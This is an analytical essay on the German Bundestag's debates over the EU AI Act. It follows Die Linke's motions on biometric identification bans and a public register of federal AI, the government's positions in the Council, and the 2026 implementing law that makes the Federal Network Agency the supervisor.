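The EU database of high-risk systems keeps entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public, and these entries contain fewer details than others. To guard against errors, two people must normally confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in the same four areas.

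Civil society groups had asked for firmer limits. They warned EU lawmakers in epicenter.works' *An die EU-Gesetzgeber:innen* that police and migration authorities were increasingly using AI, and that some systems enabled harmful and discriminatory surveillance.

Domscheit-Berg's position on migration is much less clear than her position on cameras. The June 2023 motion lists migrants without a permanent right of residence among the groups at risk of discrimination, alongside children, disabled people, older people and welfare recipients, and calls for especially high standards of transparency, explanation and correction for these groups. Neither that motion nor the March 2024 motion makes a demand specifically about borders or asylum. She may have said more in interviews or speeches.

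Two of her general demands would still have made a difference. Germany's asylum office uses software that estimates an applicant's origin from a speech sample. If the software places a Syrian applicant in the wrong country, the Act entitles the applicant to an explanation of its part in the decision, unless other law restricts this right. The June 2023 motion would have added human review and access to the data. It also called for a public register of all AI systems in federal use, which would have included the asylum office's software.

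At the May 2024 hearing, Domscheit-Berg returned to the register and asked what advantage there would be in listing all state AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Vieth-Ditlmann replied that it would help people understand and challenge decisions, and would keep authorities from developing the same thing twice. The Commission advised against extra national registration duties because the Act had fully harmonised such duties.

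### What became of the motion

The evidence found so far includes no record of a vote on the March 2024 motion. If the Bundestag never decided on it, the motion lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in March 2025. Either way, the ban did not become law, since Die Linke asked for it again on 17 March 2026.

Vogtschmidt and colleagues repeated much of the earlier reasoning and both demands. They updated the reference for stricter national law, but for live searches they still cited Article 5(1)(d), which in the published Act contains the ban on crime prediction. They also wanted the government to examine how it could stop face search services such as PimEyes and Clearview AI, which match a photo against pictures from the internet. On migration, they were more specific than the 2023 motion, saying that asylum seekers could come under suspicion simply because pictures show them in a certain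 part of town.

All four committees that dealt with the motion advised the Bundestag on 10 June 2026 to reject it. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the CDU/CSU and SPD voted against the motion in the lead committee, the Greens and Die Linke voted for it, and the AfD abstained. But the AfD spoke against the motion, arguing that a blanket ban would block tools that could be useful against danger and crime. The Greens doubted that the technology helped the security authorities much and wanted to rule out both live and retrospective identification.

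The SPD thought a bill already before parliament met the motion's main aims. In February 2024, its Bundestag group had listed better protection against remote biometric identification among the national options it wanted to use. However, Vogtschmidt and colleagues had found no restriction on such identification in the cabinet's bill to implement the Act, so the SPD's answer is hard to follow if it meant that bill.

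By contrast, a separate German bill would allow investigators to match biometric data in cases of serious crime, "in particular" those on an existing statutory list. WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers who specialise in economic crime, objected that the words "in particular" make the list merely illustrative and would allow matching for many other offences, although such matching typically affects large numbers of uninvolved people.

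## The German government's conduct in the Council

In their 2021 coalition agreement, the SPD, Greens and FDP rejected biometric recording for surveillance and promised to guarantee anonymity in public. They also wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. In Brussels, their government opposed live identification but did not want EU law to forbid identifying people later from recordings. Die Linke regarded this as a breach of the agreement.

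### Who made the accusation

Sitte made the broadest criticism in the committee session of 8 November 2023. According to the Bundestag's record, Sitte said that the government evidently represented the single market very well, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less so. Sitte based this on government reports, answers to the party's interpellations and the little the party had learned about the trilogue. Sitte added that face recognition was coming in "through the back door". Domscheit-Berg, who had co-signed the motion under discussion, did not speak on that item.

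Domscheit-Berg had made the narrower charge in July, when she signed an interpellation with Sitte and other colleagues. In question 8, they asked the government to justify its support for retrospective identification and the "deviation" from the coalition agreement that came with it. She came closest to making the point alone at the hearing of 15 May 2024, where she asked a question about the coalition agreement that makes sense only if the agreement covered recordings too. This reading also had support in the governing coalition. According to the Bundestag's transcript, Tobias Bacherle of the Greens asked another expert how Germany could make the fullest use of its room for stricter national law in light of the agreement.

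### The answers of August 2023

On 25 August 2023, the economics ministry answered the interpellation from Sitte and colleagues. In its preface, it described the German position as the Council's text of December 2022 plus the improvements implied by a statement Germany had entered in the minutes. It would not discuss how Germany would carry out the Act until the text was final. The table gives the government's replies on the main points.

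| Question | What the signatories asked | What the government answered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 8c | Why support retrospective identification despite the coalition agreement, and why is it constitutional? | No breach. EU law should not exclude it, for instance for analysing evidence. Any use in Germany needs a constitutional legal basis |
| 8d | Who will define terms such as "remote" and "almost simultaneous"? | The definition is clear enough, and the courts can refine it |
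| 8e | Should member states be free to allow live identification? | Reference to the preface |
| 8f | Should police and migration authorities be exempt from having two people confirm a match? | A summary of the rule, and a reminder that Germany had agreed to the Council text |
| 15 | Is it enough to class emotion recognition as high-risk? | Still coordinating |
| 5b | Should generative AI always count as high-risk? | No. Proportionate requirements are under review |
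| 6 | Should providers have to disclose copyrighted training data? | Still coordinating |
| 30 | Should foundation models count as high-risk? | Not at present, because they have no specific purpose |
| 26 | Which German authorities could supervise the Act? | A decision after the negotiations |
| 26a to 26c | Is it right that authorities can check most high-risk systems only after they are on the market? | The usual European system of market surveillance has proved itself |

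The answer to question 8 is weaker than it looks, because the government quoted only the passage against biometric recording "for surveillance purposes". Arguably, a detective who examines evidence is not conducting surveillance. But the government was negotiating EU law, and the agreement's sentence about EU law refers to biometric recognition in public spaces without mentioning a purpose. The government's stronger argument was that leaving a technique legal under EU law does not authorise the German police to use it. That is true, and Domscheit-Berg's motion of March 2024 relied on the same freedom to legislate at home. But that freedom did not protect people in countries whose governments wanted to use the technique.

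The government left parts of question 8 unanswered. The signatories had asked on what occasions it planned to use retrospective identification, and it gave only the example of evidence. They had also cited criticism from the EU's data protection authorities, a European Parliament study and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The government acknowledged the risks described in the European documents and said it was taking their proposals into account, but it did not mention the High Commissioner.

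The government gave the signatories fuller answers on general-purpose AI and supervision. It refused high-risk status to foundation models for the same reason Kemmer of the CDU/CSU gave in November. It would not press for an authority to check high-risk systems before sale, which was one of Die Linke's main demands. Schools that used ChatGPT could become providers of a high-risk system, depending on what they used it for. The government supported leaving older high-risk systems outside the Act until somebody significantly changed them. It saw no gap in the right to human review, arguing that a person makes the final decision in a partly automated procedure. Die Linke's demand on human review addressed the doubt that this person does more than confirm the software's suggestion, but the government's reply did not.

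According to one disclosure, the police's joint IT programme, P20, included four projects involving AI, and the government thought some of them would probably count as high-risk.

A government's legitimate interest in keeping its fallback positions private during negotiations does not explain all the gaps. More than eight months after Germany agreed to a Council text that classed emotion recognition as high-risk, its ministries were still working out whether they supported that classification.

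Sitte raised this silence in a plenary debate on 13 October 2023 about a CDU/CSU motion on the Act. According to the Bundestag's record, Sitte said that the public could hardly follow the negotiations, that the government's answers showed its own positions to be just as opaque, and that this undermined parliament's right to oversee the government. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU, who otherwise wanted the opposite of what Die Linke wanted from the Act, agreed on this point, calling out "Those weren't answers!" Sitte also objected that the draft placed heavier burdens on schools, public authorities, small firms and charities that build on foundation models than on the large companies that supply them, and said those companies could even expect exceptions that let them assess their own systems. Kemmer called this nonsense.

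### From the Council text to the final vote

The member states adopted their common position unanimously in December 2022. According to reports in January 2023, Germany wanted stricter rules on biometrics than that text contained, and later statements were consistent with this. Anna Christmann of the economics ministry told the committee in November that EU law should rule out live identification in public spaces. Germany also shared the European Parliament's aim of banning biometric categorisation that discriminates against or intimidates people. For recordings, she wanted to balance the necessary bans against investigators' need to analyse evidence.

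The government moved the other way on foundation models. In August it was still examining requirements for generative AI and pointed to the Council's rules on general-purpose systems as a way to address the risks. Seven weeks later Michael Theurer of the FDP, a state secretary in the digital ministry, told the plenary that the government wanted only self-regulation for foundation models. He spoke directly after Sitte, who had called for binding duties on the models' developers. In November Germany, France and Italy jointly proposed that developers commit themselves to codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

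Some observers feared that this would sink the talks, but the negotiators apparently settled the matter at their first meeting in December, according to Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, on the news site netzpolitik.org. The second meeting was about the police. Henning published the list of changes that the Council put forward there:

- The police could sort people biometrically by race, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat.
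- The ban on emotion recognition would cover only workplaces and education.
- Retrospective identification would count as high-risk, and its users would have to notify the authorities.
- Live identification would be legal for certain searches and threats, in states that chose to allow it.
- Member states could pass stricter laws on retrospective identification.

The list is a joint Council document and does not show which government asked for what, so it is poor evidence against Germany in particular. The first and fourth items conflict with what Christmann had told the committee a month earlier, so Germany had either failed to persuade the others or given way. The second and third were compatible with German policy, to the extent that Germany had one. The last item remained in the Act, and Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues based their call for a German ban on that clause.

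The argument in Berlin continued after the deal. In January 2024 the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, was still withholding consent, and a German abstention seemed possible. At the end of the month the coalition agreed to approve the text, and on 2 February the member states' ambassadors endorsed it unanimously.

The government could point to three constraints. Its coalition parties disagreed about the Act, with the FDP worried about companies and the Greens about surveillance, and when they could not agree on a position, the government tended to say it was "still coordinating". Germany was also only one of 27 member states. Christmann said that it was closer to the European Parliament on some points than other member states were and was trying to mediate. Time was also short, as she wanted the Act finished before the European elections of June 2024 to give companies and users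 legal certainty.

A law passes the Council with the votes of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population. Germany has just under a fifth, so it could not have forced a ban on retrospective identification on governments that wanted the technology. If it had found enough partners to block the deal, there might have been no Act, and so no EU ban on live identification. I think this is a good defence of Germany's final vote but a poor one of its earlier position, because the government itself had asked for retrospective identification to stay legal.

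Germany used its influence to push for lighter rules on foundation models, which supports Sitte's claim about the single market. Limited weight does not explain this push either, because Germany, France and Italy together have almost half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the text.

Other evidence counts against that claim. The government told Sitte and colleagues that it was pressing for rights for people affected by AI, although product law does not normally contain such rights. Parsa Marvi of the SPD said in November that, as far as his party knew, the government was also arguing for more openness about energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. Christmann replied that the German position centred on products and business because the Act regulates products.

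### Supervision and a public register at home

Die Linke's motion of June 2023 had also asked for measures the government could largely take without the EU, above all a properly funded supervisory authority and a public register of all AI in federal use. In November Christmann wanted the existing authorities in each sector to supervise AI as well. Whether Germany needed a new authority would become clear later.

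At the hearing of May 2024, Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, told the committee that the supervisory authority would need independence, ideally its own budget, and staff who understood fundamental rights as well as technology. She expected the start-up costs to run into millions and noted for comparison that the financial regulator BaFin spends several hundred million euros a year. Since building a new authority would take too long, she advised starting with an existing one. David Roth-Isigkeit, the law professor from Speyer, wanted supervision concentrated at federal level. He warned that a federal AI centre could not share the work with sector authorities run by the states, because the constitution does not allow such mixed administration.

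Domscheit-Berg left discussion of the supervisor's budget to others. When she asked about a register of all state AI systems, Vieth-Ditlmann said that the EU's database of high-risk systems would have standard interfaces, so Germany could easily extend it. Fetic recommended learning from the Netherlands, which already had a register.

A few weeks later Domscheit-Berg was first signatory of a minor interpellation on AI in federal ministries and agencies. It contains the sharpest criticism of the government found under her name, though Sitte and others also signed it. The signatories wrote that federal bodies gave the impression of using AI without systematic risk assessment, protection against discrimination or evaluation, and that this was especially worrying for high-risk uses. They also expected all AI already in use when the Act took effect to remain unregulated, but the Act's bans apply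 to those systems too, and high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2024) replied in July with long tables of applications. The Foreign Office had software that sorted emails from the public and suggested a standard reply. The medicines agency was trying to predict shortages, and the environment agency looked for wind turbines in satellite images. None of the three systems made fully automated decisions.

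On most questions about the police and the intelligence services, the government refused to give details even in classified form. It argued, among other things, that an opponent who knew which data a service used could falsify that data before the service bought it. This is a plausible reason for hiding methods and sources, but a less convincing one for withholding how these systems had been evaluated, at least from members of parliament cleared to read secret documents. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues also asked how often the government had informed the responsible parliamentary bodies about AI in the security services. It replied that it did so continuously and whenever there was occasion, but gave no number.

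The German government was no more definite about supervision. In 2023 it declined to name a supervisory authority because the Act had no final text. In July 2024, after the Council had adopted the Act, the government was still examining its options. It was also still considering how the Act's risk levels would affect federal AI, more than a year after conceding that it had no binding risk model of its own.

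When asked whether it planned a register for the whole country, for federal bodies only or not at all, the government did not say which. It replied that it was developing a "marketplace of AI possibilities", where authorities could find suitable software, and was taking a transparency register into account as part of that work. Such a marketplace helps officials avoid paying twice for the same program, but it would help a citizen who wants to challenge a decision only if it were public.

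The implementing law that the Bundestag passed in June 2026 makes the Federal Network Agency the central supervisor wherever no specialised authority is responsible. The agency must also handle complaints, advise companies and run at least one test environment for new applications. heise's *Bundestag passes AI law* estimates the running costs at 15.9 million euros a year for the federal government and 33.1 million for the states, and reports that the law does not require a register of AI used by public authorities.
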